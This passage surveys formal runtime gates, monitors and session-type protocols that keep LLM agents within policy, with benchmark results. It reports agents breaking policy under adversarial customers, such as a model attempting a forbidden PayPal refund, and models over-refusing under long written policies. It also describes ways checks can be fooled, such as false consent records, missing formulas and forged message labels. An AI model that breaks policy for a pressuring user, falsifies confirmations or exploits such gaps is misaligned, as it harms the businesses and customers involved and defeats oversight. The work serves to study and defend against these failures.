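The fourth step allows a call that creates a duty, such as opening a file that the agent must later close, because the trace can still end properly. When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C adds an end event to the trace and runs the solver again. If a duty is still unmet, the session ends with an error.

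The solver has up to two minutes to find the formula satisfiable. If it does not, Agent-C treats the call as forbidden, so a timeout may block a permitted call but will not allow a violation.

Regenerating part of a call requires access to token probabilities, so with commercial models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again after each rejected call. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It completed 42.1% of the retail tasks with regeneration and 36.5% with repeated prompts. It wrote about 359 tokens per model call with regeneration, compared with about 600 tokens with repeated prompts.

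### Agent-C's theorem and its premises

Kamath and colleagues prove that a call which Agent-C passes on never breaks the rules. If the trace $\tau$ complies with the rules $\Psi$ and Agent-C returns the call $c$, the extended trace complies too:

$$\tau \vdash \Psi\ \wedge\ \text{Agent-C returns } c\ \Rightarrow\ \tau\,c \vdash \Psi$$

By induction, every run that ends normally complies with all the rules, including the After rules. The theorem does not cover runs that end with an error.

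The proof assumes that the solver's positive answers are correct, that rules refer only to results the tools have already returned, and that nothing else changes the tools' data while the agent is working. In a real shop, customers and staff change orders all the time, so the data can change between the check and the call. The database could prevent this by locking the record during that time.

The theorem also assumes that the trace is accurate. For rules that require the customer's consent, the agent in the tests had a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval in the trace. If a model calls this tool when the customer has not agreed, the trace records a false confirmation and the rule counts as satisfied. Sikaroudi's library avoids this problem for decisions reserved for a human, because only the application can supply the human's answer.

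### What Agent-C changed

The tests used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, plus 34 new hostile tasks in which a simulated customer tries to make the agent break the policy. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The hostile tasks considerably lowered both models' conformance without Agent-C. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 23.5% of the 17 hostile retail tasks and did the harm the customer wanted in 29.4% of them.

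In one example, a customer returns an order and demands that the refund go to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions included a policy that prohibited this, but it attempted the PayPal refund anyway. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

On the ordinary tasks, the unrestricted models broke fewer rules:

| | Retail: conformance | Retail: tasks completed | Airline: conformance | Airline: tasks completed |
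|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

A task counts as completed here only if the agent broke no rule on the way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tasks that the unrestricted agent also finished, but while breaking a rule. Kamath and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agents finished regardless of violations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

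The weaker open-weight models improved more. Qwen3-32B went from 25.5% to 53.3% on retail tasks and from 17.3% to 35.8% on airline tasks. On the airline tasks, an older rule-based gate called AgentSpec reached a slightly higher 38.7%, but it let violations through in about a fifth of the tasks. Agent-C also lengthened Qwen3-32B's ordinary tasks by about 44%, from an average of 333 seconds to 480.

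### Soteria: proofs about a plan

Agent-C checks one call at a time, so it may allow a series of calls that leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish the job. Soteria has the model write a plan first and tries to prove that the plan is correct before any tool runs.

The plan is a guarded transition system. Like an automaton, it has states and transitions, but each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and may have a guard, a condition on data collected so far. He and colleagues illustrate this with the request "Cancel reservation RES123". In their simplified policy, the agent must first verify that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of the booking. The model writes this plan:

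| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | look up the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if the hours are at most 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel the reservation | DONE |

Soteria translates the plan into proof tasks for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. For each state, Soteria builds a formula describing everything known about the plan's data at that point. Dafny then tries to prove three properties.

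**Tool contracts.** Each tool has a precondition that its inputs must meet and a postcondition that describes its results. The facts known in DO_CANCEL must imply the cancellation tool's precondition.

**Progress** requires that each intermediate state be reachable and that some transition out of it always be possible. The plan passes because the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

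**Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must satisfy every rule. For the check on flown flights, the rule is:

$$\forall c{:}\,\text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c'{:}\,\text{NoFlown}.\quad c' \prec c\ \wedge\ c'.\text{reservation} = c.\text{reservation}\ \wedge\ c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

To check such rules, Soteria adds a log to the proof, with an entry for each relevant tool call along a path. On the path to DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no call to NoFlown. The rule requires that call before the cancellation, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent does anything to the reservation.

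The model receives the error and can revise the plan, up to eight times in the main tests. Here it has to add a state that calls NoFlown. Because the rule requires the result "true", the plan also needs a guard that keeps the agent from cancelling if the result is "false".

The proofs assume that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If a tool returns a result that violates its postcondition, Soteria aborts the run. Plans cannot contain loops, although the model writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation.

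Long plans often failed verification, so Soteria has a library of smaller plans for standard procedures, such as cancellations and refunds. The verifier checks each of these once and then treats it like a tool with a contract. In a test on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with the library and 38 of 60 without it.

### The gate removed the violations

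In Soteria's usual mode, the model receives the remaining steps of its verified plan as a flowchart but may call any tool. This lets it look up a second reservation that the customer asks about but the plan does not mention, a harmless lookup that a stricter mode would block. But the model can also skip a required step, and it sometimes runs out of attempts before it has a verified plan, so Soteria also checks every call at run time. If the model tries to cancel a reservation without checking for flown flights, the gate blocks the call and returns an instruction to run the check first.

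He and colleagues added the parts one by one on the 50 airline tasks. "Success" again means that the agent completed the task without a violation:

| | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proofs | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan, with library | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
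| All of these and the gate | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model, leaving 10 for one and 24 for the other. The gate eliminated the rest. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the gate, but without it, more than a third of those completed tasks included a violation.

The experiment did not test the gate without a plan, so it can't show how much the plans add, though a comparison with AgentSpec gives some indication. In five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec in 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Soteria was limited to three attempts at each plan in those runs. AgentSpec let through about four violations per run.

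### Better results on conversations, fewer finished tasks on Toolathlon

The full test of 207 tasks used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and conformance was 100% for all four. Besides airline and retail conversations, the test included 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and command lines. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

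| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without Soteria | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without Soteria and without a violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed with Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task without Soteria | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task with Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

The plans seem to have helped most on the retail tasks. Without Soteria, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. In tasks that required a change to the records, it called the right tool only 57% of the time, compared with 100% when it had a plan that named the tool and its arguments.

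Conversations cost more because each turn needs a new plan. For GPT-5.4-mini, the cost of an airline task rose from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, which can save more money by preventing wasted steps than it costs.

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 tasks without Soteria and 8 with it. Soteria still has the higher success rate, because 8 of the 13 tasks involved a violation and so don't count as successes. Which result is better depends on how much the rules matter. The most common violations were writing a file without first looking at the existing files, or without reading the new file back. All 13 outcomes still passed the benchmark, so a user who mainly wants the work done might prefer the agent without Soteria.

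The duty to read a file back is a liveness property:

$$\forall w{:}\,\text{write}\ \ \exists r{:}\,\text{read}.\quad w \prec r\ \wedge\ w.\text{path} = r.\text{path}$$

The gate can block calls but cannot force the model to make a required read after a write, so Soteria rejects any plan with a path that ends before that read and checks for unmet duties when the task is complete. If the model departs from the plan and stops right after writing, the final check can report the missing read but cannot perform it. No such violation occurred in the tests, so compliance was 100%, but the gate's design guarantees that result only for the other rules.

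### Who checks the formulas?

He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules from each benchmark's policy and then corrected the drafts by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. This produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the test results, they corrected formulas that misrepresented the policy and added missing ones.

The audit matters because the same formulas control the gate and define conformance, so if a rule is missing, the gate lets violations of it through and the score stays at 100%. The published list still has some gaps. For example, the airline owes $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula checks that the compensation is one of these two amounts per passenger, and another checks that an earlier lookup found a cancelled or delayed flight. Neither formula connects the amount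 to the reason, so an agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay still conforms.

The two systems also have different refund rules. Agent-C requires the original payment method or a gift card, while Soteria's formula accepts any payment method in the customer's profile. The PayPal refund that Agent-C blocked would conform to Soteria's rules, although both groups report 100% conformance on closely related versions of the same shop. The policy allows only gift cards that the customer already has, but Agent-C's formula just checks whether the payment method's identifier contains "gift_card".

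Language models can write usable rules on their own, at least in this setting. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into rules for Agent-C. Qwen3-8B conformed to the policy 100% of the time and completed 42.1% of tasks with these rules, the same as with the handwritten ones. The matching scores do not prove that the two sets of rules have the same meaning, and the generated set contained extra checks.

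### Contracts that keep the automaton

Instead of storing the whole trace, a system can keep the automaton small and store the data separately. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) do this in ContrAgent, the system described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Before each step of the automaton, ordinary code evaluates a fixed list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the agent has made at most two transfers" or "this account matches the stored one". The automaton reads only the answers. Its number of states stays finite because the counters and stored values are kept outside it.

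For the payment rule, the code would store the original card and report whether the new refund matches it. For the $n$ orders, it would have to store which ones the customer has confirmed. The $2^n$ combinations are then represented only in memory, but the guarantee depends on the code that maintains it. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume that the surrounding software reports events faithfully.

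Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorizations and guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorized limit. If the service fails, the system reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent. The system also searches the whole set of contracts for conflicts, such as one that allows at most five calls to a tool and another that requires more than seven.

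ContrAgent can enforce some follow-up duties by restricting the agent's next action. If a contract requires a certain tool call immediately after a trigger, the gate rejects everything else until the agent makes that call. If the duty has no deadline, the system reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still hasn't fulfilled the duty.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks from seven fields such as banking and healthcare. The policy permits some of the requests and forbids others:

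| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions worked less well for longer policies. When a task had ten or more constraints, the agent with written instructions completed only 18% of permitted tasks because it refused too much. With ContrAgent, the agent completed at least 77% of permitted tasks at every policy length. ContrAgent added about 0.14 seconds to a task, compared with 1.3 seconds for the second model. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still stopped 98% of forbidden tasks, while written instructions stopped only 45%. But completion of permitted tasks with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because the gate can't make the model more capable.

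The same contracts can score recorded runs, but a conformance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rules it counts, because a single rule can largely determine the result. On τ²-bench, 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs contained a turn with both a message to the customer and a tool call, which the policies forbid. No task was free of violations in all four attempts. When this rule was excluded, Claude completed between 19% and 59% of tasks correctly and without violations in all four attempts, depending on the domain.

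### From blocking to scoring and training

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use first-order temporal rules to block calls, to score finished runs and to train models. To check a rule about every file or every order, their software collects the relevant values from the trace and tests the rule for each one. It leaves rules about what must eventually happen until the run is over. The score is the share of rules that the run satisfied, weighted by importance:

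$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

One experiment compared two kinds of gate by running seven models on artificial procedures with simple arithmetic tools. The lenient gate blocked a forbidden call and gave a warning, but allowed the call if the model repeated it. The lenient gate raised the score for five models, for example from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and slightly lowered it for the other two, which were strong models.

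The strict gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower with this gate than with none, including Kimi-K2.6, which dropped from 0.83 to 0.72. Ending the run prevents further mistakes, but it also leaves the procedure's remaining required steps undone. Elkoussy and Perez add that stopping halfway through a real transaction could itself do harm.

The score made up half of the training reward, and the rest was based on the final answer and on similarity to a model solution. After training, the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 0.56 to 0.78 on the full benchmark, and its rate of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. This kind of training gives no guarantee, but it can reduce the number of calls a gate has to block.

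A rule about every item in a set is automatically satisfied when the set is empty. In another test, models answered questions about software projects under the rule that every name and file path in the answer must appear in some tool's output. Elkoussy and Perez then told the models to answer only from what they had retrieved or refuse. The share of answers that satisfied the rule went up, but for the larger models most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain no names or file paths.

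### Predicting a violation

Some violations are easier to prevent well in advance. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot leaves to fetch a package, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but the risk grows with every minute it stays away.

A shield handles such cases by planning for the worst behavior that its model of the environment allows. ProbGuard instead learns what usually happens from recorded runs. It reduces each situation to a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "robot in kitchen", and counts how often one list follows another. In ProbGuard's data, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on in the next recorded situation. The basic estimate of the probability of that transition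 is therefore 31/184, or about 17%. Together, these estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

From the chain, a program computes the probability that a run starting in state $s$ never reaches an unsafe state. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$:

$$\Pr(\text{no unsafe state is ever reached} \mid s) < \theta$$

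With a threshold of 0.9, an estimate of 0.86 triggers a warning. In the version for LangChain, a common software framework for agents, the warning is just text in the model's prompt, so the model can ignore it.

In tests with a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned before every violation. The longest warning time was 15.84 seconds at a threshold that caused no false alarms and 38.66 seconds at a stricter one, but in one scenario with a lower threshold the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. The driving software was not a language model. In tests with household agents that were language models, text warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 94% but preserved fewer of them.

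Wang and colleagues also prove that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is very likely to be close to the true one. But they used only 30 runs per driving scenario, far too few for the theorem to apply. The estimate also describes the agent as it behaved in the recordings, so it may not hold once interventions change the agent's behavior. Ray found the same weakness in data from ungated runs.

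## Session types for conversations between agents

The gates described so far stand between one agent and its tools. A refund can also involve a supervisor and a payment service, each running its own program and exchanging messages with the others. A protocol for such a conversation has to specify what each party may send and what it must be ready to receive, and session types specify both.

### A login and its dual

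A session type describes the conversation from one party's side. Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice*, build the types for two-party conversations from a few parts, where $S$ stands for the rest of the conversation:

- $!\,l(B).S$ means "send a message with label $l$ and content of type $B$, then continue with $S$".
- $?\,l(B).S$ means "receive such a message, then continue with $S$".
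- $\oplus\{\dots\}$ lists several messages, of which this party chooses one to send.
- $\&\{\dots\}$ lists several messages, of which the other party chooses one, so this party must be ready for all of them.
- $\text{rec}\ X.S$ marks a point in the conversation, and a later $X$ goes back to it.
- $\text{end}$ finishes the conversation.

Their main example is a login. The client sends a name and a password, which are both strings. The server answers either with "success" and a token or with "failure" and an error number, and after a failure the client tries again. If the conversation ends once the client has its token, the client's type is:

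$$\text{rec}\ X.\ !\text{Auth}(\text{Str},\text{Str}).\ \&\{\ ?\text{Succ}(\text{Str}).\text{end},\ \ ?\text{Fail}(\text{Int}).X\ \}$$

The server needs the mirror image of this type, called its dual. To obtain it, one replaces every "send" with "receive" and every $\oplus$ with $\&$, and vice versa:

$$\text{rec}\ X.\ ?\text{Auth}(\text{Str},\text{Str}).\ \oplus\{\ !\text{Succ}(\text{Str}).\text{end},\ \ !\text{Fail}(\text{Int}).X\ \}$$

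A type-checker checks every path through a program's code before the program runs. A client with no code to handle Fail does not pass, even if the server it talks to never sends Fail. The rule for sending is looser. A program doesn't have to use every message it may choose from, so a server that answers every login with Fail passes.

If the client passes the check against its type and the server against the dual, neither ever receives a message it is not ready for. The conversation is also free of deadlock, meaning that it stops only when both sides have reached $\text{end}$. Like Concordat's check for dead ends, deadlock freedom does not rule out endless loops, such as one in which every login fails.

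### One protocol for all parties

Three parties can deadlock even when each pair agrees on the messages that pass between them. Suppose the agent waits for the supervisor's approval before asking the payment service for money, the supervisor waits for the payment service to confirm that there are funds, and the payment service waits for the agent's request before confirming anything. Each party is waiting for another, so nobody sends the first message.

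Multiparty session types avoid such circles by starting from a single description of the whole conversation, called the global type. A procedure called projection then derives a local type for each party, which keeps only the messages that party sends or receives. If every party's program type-checks against its local type, each party receives only messages it expects, and there is no deadlock.

A global type enforces the order of messages only where the parties can observe it. In *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, Bocchi, Chen and colleagues give the example of a message from one party to another followed by a message between two different parties. The second sender cannot know when the first message has arrived, so the two messages may travel in either order. A developer who needs a fixed order has to add a message that connects the two exchanges.

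Projection can also fail. Take this global type for a refund, in which the agent proposes an amount, the supervisor decides, and the payment service reports the outcome to the agent:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{agent} \to \text{supervisor} : \text{propose(Int)}.\\
&\text{supervisor} \to \text{agent} : \{\\
&\qquad \text{approve}.\ \ \text{payments} \to \text{agent} : \text{paid(Int)}.\ \text{end},\\
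&\qquad \text{reject}.\ \ \text{payments} \to \text{agent} : \text{closed}.\ \text{end}\ \}
\end{aligned}$$

The supervisor's local type has it receive a proposal and answer with "approve" or "reject". The agent's local type has it send a proposal, receive the decision, and then receive "paid" or "closed". The payment service should send "paid" after an approval and "closed" after a rejection, but it receives no message about the decision. If it sends "paid" after a rejection, the agent is still waiting for "closed" and cannot continue.

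When a party is not involved in a choice, projection has to merge what that party does in each branch to derive its local type. Bocchi and colleagues allow this if the party receives a message from the same sender in every branch, because it can then tell from the message which branch was chosen. Branches in which the party has to send different messages cannot be merged, so the payment service has no local type and the whole protocol is rejected before anything runs.

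The protocol works if the supervisor also informs the payment service:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{agent} \to \text{supervisor} : \text{propose(Int)}.\\
&\text{supervisor} \to \text{agent} : \{\\
&\qquad \text{approve}.\ \ \text{supervisor} \to \text{payments} : \text{authorize(Int)}.\ \ \text{payments} \to \text{agent} : \text{paid(Int)}.\ \text{end},\\
&\qquad \text{reject}.\ \ \text{supervisor} \to \text{payments} : \text{cancel}.\ \ \text{payments} \to \text{agent} : \text{closed}.\ \text{end}\ \}
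\end{aligned}$$

The payment service now has a local type. It receives "authorize" or "cancel" from the supervisor and then sends the agent the matching report:

$$\text{supervisor}\,?\{\ \text{authorize(Int)}.\ \text{agent}\,!\,\text{paid(Int)}.\ \text{end},\ \ \text{cancel}.\ \text{agent}\,!\,\text{closed}.\ \text{end}\ \}$$

Projection would also succeed if the agent passed on the decision instead, but the payment service would then depend on the agent to report it correctly. Projection would succeed even on the original protocol if the payment service sent "done" in both branches, because identical messages can be merged, but the service would still have no information about whether to pay.

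### When a party cannot be type-checked

A type-checker can examine the payment service because it is ordinary software. The language model and the supervisor can't be checked this way, since the model has no code that spells out its reply to each message and the supervisor is a person. Bocchi and colleagues designed their system for such mixtures of checked and unchecked parties. Each unchecked party gets its own monitor, a gate that compares every message the party sends or receives with the party's local type and drops those that don't fit.

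The researchers prove several theorems about such networks:

- Local safety: whatever the program behind a monitor does, the messages that get out fit its local type.
- Global safety: if every party has a monitor, the network as a whole satisfies all the local types.
- Transparency: a monitor makes no observable difference to a party that already follows its local type. The same holds for a whole network of such parties.
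- Session fidelity: the messages also flow through the network as the global type prescribes.

Parties that have passed a type check can run without a monitor, and global safety still holds. For the refund, only the agent and the supervisor's interface therefore need monitors.

Session fidelity is stronger than global safety. Suppose the supervisor sends "approve" and an attacker changes it to "reject" in transit. The supervisor was allowed to send "approve" and the agent was allowed to receive "reject", so neither monitor detects a violation. But the conversation no longer follows the global type. The proof of fidelity assumes that the network delivers messages unaltered, which excludes this case.

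None of these theorems guarantees that the conversation makes progress. If the agent sends the proposal as the word "eighty" instead of a number, its monitor drops the message. In Bocchi and colleagues' model, the program then carries on as if it had sent the message, while the monitor still waits for a valid proposal. The conversation is stuck, even though every message that got through was correct, because the agent is waiting for a decision on a proposal that the supervisor never received. For a language model, it would be better if the monitor returned an error, as gates on tool calls do, so that the model could try again.

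Monitors also need access to the values they check. Bocchi and colleagues let developers attach conditions to messages, such as requiring that a cash machine withdrawal not exceed the balance. In the refund protocol, a company might require the authorized amount to equal the proposed one. The supervisor's monitor has both amounts, but the payment service's monitor never received the proposed amount, so it cannot check the "authorize" message when it arrives. Bocchi and colleagues call a protocol monitorable only if the sender and receiver of each message both have all the values in its condition. A program can check this in advance.

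A rule that the amount paid must equal the amount authorized fails for the same reason. The agent receives "paid" but never "authorize". If the payment service sent its receipt to the supervisor, both monitors would have both amounts and could stop an $8,000 payment on an $80 authorization.

### Why a model's runs cannot certify it

A company may also want to use monitors to check whether an agent follows the protocol by itself. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues studied how far this is possible. Their monitor is a separate program on the connection between two parties. It forwards messages that fit the session type, halts at the first one that doesn't, and reports which side was at fault. The monitored program is a black box, meaning the monitor has access to its messages but not its code.

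They call a monitor sound if it flags only ill-typed programs, which would fail the type check, and complete if every ill-typed program has at least one run in which the monitor flags it. They prove that the monitors they generate from session types are sound. They also prove that, for any session type other than a bare $\text{end}$, no monitor of a black box can be both sound and complete.

The login example shows why. A client that never sends anything is ill-typed, because its type requires it to send Auth, so a complete monitor must flag it in some run. The monitor has to do this without having received any message from the client. It could therefore also flag a correct client that hasn't sent its login yet, so it isn't sound. A time limit does not help, because a correct client may be slow.

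The proof has a second case, for types that begin with receiving. After sending its login, the client must be ready for both Succ and Fail. Compare a correct client with a faulty one that can only handle Succ:

1. A complete monitor must flag the faulty client in some run.
2. If it does so before the client has accepted a message, it could flag the correct client in the same way.
3. If it does so afterwards, the message must have been Succ. The correct client can handle Succ and behave identically from then on, so the monitor would flag it too.

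Sending Fail on purpose does not expose the faulty client either. In their model, the client never accepts the message, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from a delay.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove a weaker form of completeness. If an ill-typed program has no unreachable code, at least one of its runs gets stuck without the other side having made a mistake. In some of these runs the program sends a wrong message and the monitor flags it, but in others the conversation stops without a verdict.

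For a language model, the closest thing to being well-typed is to respond correctly to every message the protocol allows, at every point in the conversation. A violation in the logs proves that the model falls short of this standard, but a lack of violations is inconclusive because the logs may not cover every case. For example, if the supervisor approved every refund, the logs don't show how the agent handles a rejection. Testers can send rejections deliberately to catch an agent that answers them with a forbidden message. However, a model's answer also depends on the rest of the conversation and on random sampling, so a correct answer in one test doesn't guarantee a correct one next time.

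A company can get around part of the problem by changing the rule to one a monitor can check, such as "The agent must answer within five minutes", although the monitor will then also flag agents that are merely slow. According to Bartolo Burlò and colleagues, a monitor could also detect more violations if it were told when a program has crashed or ended its session, but other cases require access to the program itself.

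A gate's guarantee holds despite the impossibility result, because the guarantee does not depend on how the model would behave without the gate. A company can therefore certify the agent and its gate as a single system.

### ZipperGen: fixed coordination around unpredictable calls

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies projection directly to language models. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. In the paper's Python system, ZipperGen, a developer writes one workflow for all participants, and the system projects it to a separate program for each. Model calls, tool calls and human decisions appear in the workflow as functions with typed inputs and outputs. The theory makes no assumption about how these functions produce their results.

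ZipperGen also fixes the kind of mistake that made the first refund protocol fail. Every choice and loop in a workflow has an owner, the participant who makes the decision. Projection adds a message from the owner to every other participant in any of the branches. In the refund, the supervisor would own the choice, and ZipperGen would generate the message informing the payment service of the decision. Projection therefore works for every well-typed workflow, and the developer does not have to check whether branches can be merged.

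Bollig and colleagues prove that the projected programs do what the workflow describes, apart from the added messages, and that they are free of deadlock, by which they mean that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. They checked the proofs by computer in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The results cover only finite runs, so they apply only if every loop eventually ends.

One example workflow has a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrator. The planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If so, it sends the plan to the reviewer and then immediately to the executor. The orchestrator collects the reviewer's critique and the executor's result and writes a summary. If the orchestrator processed messages in order of arrival and the result came first, the run could not finish properly. To prevent this, the planner also notifies the orchestrator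 that a review is under way, so the orchestrator reads the critique first.

This workflow cannot deadlock, but the executor may finish carrying out the plan before the reviewer has read it. Bollig and colleagues point out that the review affects the summary but does not delay execution. If the plan were to delete customer records, the reviewer's objection might come too late. A developer who wants the review first has to write the workflow so that the executor gets the plan only after the reviewer has answered, and projection will then preserve that order.

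### When a model's output does not parse

The theorems assume that each call returns values of the right types. If the workflow needs "true" or "false" from the planner and the model writes a paragraph about the merits of the plan, the proofs no longer cover the run. What happens next depends on the code around the call.

If that code stops the planner's program, participants waiting for its messages will wait forever. If it repeats the call until the output parses, the call may never return. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return, and the timeouts needed to handle them, to future work. Constrained decoding can guarantee the format of a finished output, which removes most of the problem for developers who have access to it. A default value such as "needs review" also keeps the conversation going, but the developer has to choose a safe default.

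ZipperGen handles this more strictly when a model writes the workflow itself. The system parses the generated workflow and checks its types and data flow before running any of it. In a small test, models had to write a workflow that distributed the calculation $(2-4)(2+3) + 3/(3-x)$ over three calculators, with $x$ equal to 2 or 3. The instructions defined the result as 0 for $x = 3$, where the calculation divides by zero. When a workflow failed the checks, the model received the error and could try again, up to eight attempts per run. Each model had ten runs.

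| Model | Workflow accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced an acceptable workflow. All of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that every accepted workflow ran to the end, including those that computed the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 always wrote valid workflows, but more of its accepted workflows gave wrong results than any other model's. The faulty workflows replaced only the division with 0, instead of the whole result, and returned −10.

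### What monitoring costs

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues measured how much their monitors slowed down ordinary software by comparing direct communication with communication through a monitor. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

| Conversation | Increase in response time |
|---|---|
| Web requests (HTTP) | 4.8% |
| Email to Postfix, a widely used mail server | 6.7% |
| Simple "ping" and "pong" messages over HTTP | 13.8% |
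| Email to a minimal test server | 34.0% |

The test server accepts emails and does nothing with them, so it responds in a fraction of a millisecond, and even a tiny delay is a large percentage of that time. In these tests, the monitor ran in the same process as the trusted party. Communication was slower when the monitor ran in a separate process. Either delay is negligible compared with a call to a large language model, which often takes seconds.

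*NEST* (Larsen, Scalas and colleagues, 2026) moves the monitors into network switches, the devices that pass data between machines. The system turns a local type into a table. Each row contains a state, a sender, a receiver, a message label and the next state, and the switch drops any message that matches no row. The owner of a network can therefore enforce a protocol on machines whose software belongs to someone else. A program on one of these machines can't turn the monitor off, which is useful if the program is an agent that can run its own code.

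The main drawback is that the system can handle only some protocols. A switch has little memory, so it has to accept or drop each message immediately instead of holding it until its turn. But messages from different senders can overtake each other. In the repaired refund protocol, the payment service's "paid" may reach the agent's switch before the supervisor's "approve". The switch lets "paid" through, and from then on it accepts only "approve" from the supervisor, because "reject" no longer fits.

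In the unrepaired protocol, if the payment service guessed "paid" and the supervisor then decided against the refund, the switch would drop the supervisor's "reject". Larsen and colleagues prove that their monitors never interfere with well-behaved parties, but only for protocols in which every message sent is eventually read and any two parties take turns. The unrepaired refund protocol fails the first condition. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a protocol meets that condition, but projection from a global type can ensure that it does.

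NEST also rejects some harmless protocols. For example, it rejects one in which a party repeatedly receives one message from a first sender and then one from a second, because the second sender may get any number of messages ahead and the switch would need a separate state for each number. The current version allows up to 15 roles and 63 labels, and each message has to fit into a single network packet. A packet usually carries about 1,500 bytes, which is less than many answers from a language model.

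Larsen and colleagues tested NEST on a simulated network, using ten protocols with two to seven participants, including an online shop, an auction and a multiplayer game. In some tests, the network lost 1% of packets, duplicated 1% and added delays of up to 100 milliseconds. They report that the monitors accepted valid packets and rejected invalid ones. The switches were simulated in software, so the tests can't show how fast the monitors would be on real hardware. The proof does not cover lost or duplicated packets, which NEST handles with additional checks.

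The table has no column for a message's content, so it cannot limit the amount in "authorize". The switch also takes the label from a header that the sender's software writes, so it forwards a message that has the right label but the wrong content.

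## Restricting the written reasoning

The agent may work out the wrong refund before it sends its first message, even if every message between the agent, the supervisor and the payment service has the right label. Developers who have access to the model's written reasoning can extend the protocol to it, for example by requiring every step to be a calculation that a program can check. But the model uses this text to solve the problem, so an overly strict rule can make its answers worse.

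### What a model can compute without working

The strictest grammar allows only a final answer. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that such a grammar limits the problems a model can solve. Suppose the refund agent gets a list of transfers between accounts. It must answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether money could have passed from the customer to a known fraudster, through any number of accounts in between. This is the problem of finding a path in a network, and the proof applies to it as follows:

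1. The grammar allows two outputs, so the model has to answer with a single token.
2. To produce one token, the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown in 2023 that a circuit of fixed depth can do the same calculation, provided that the model's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
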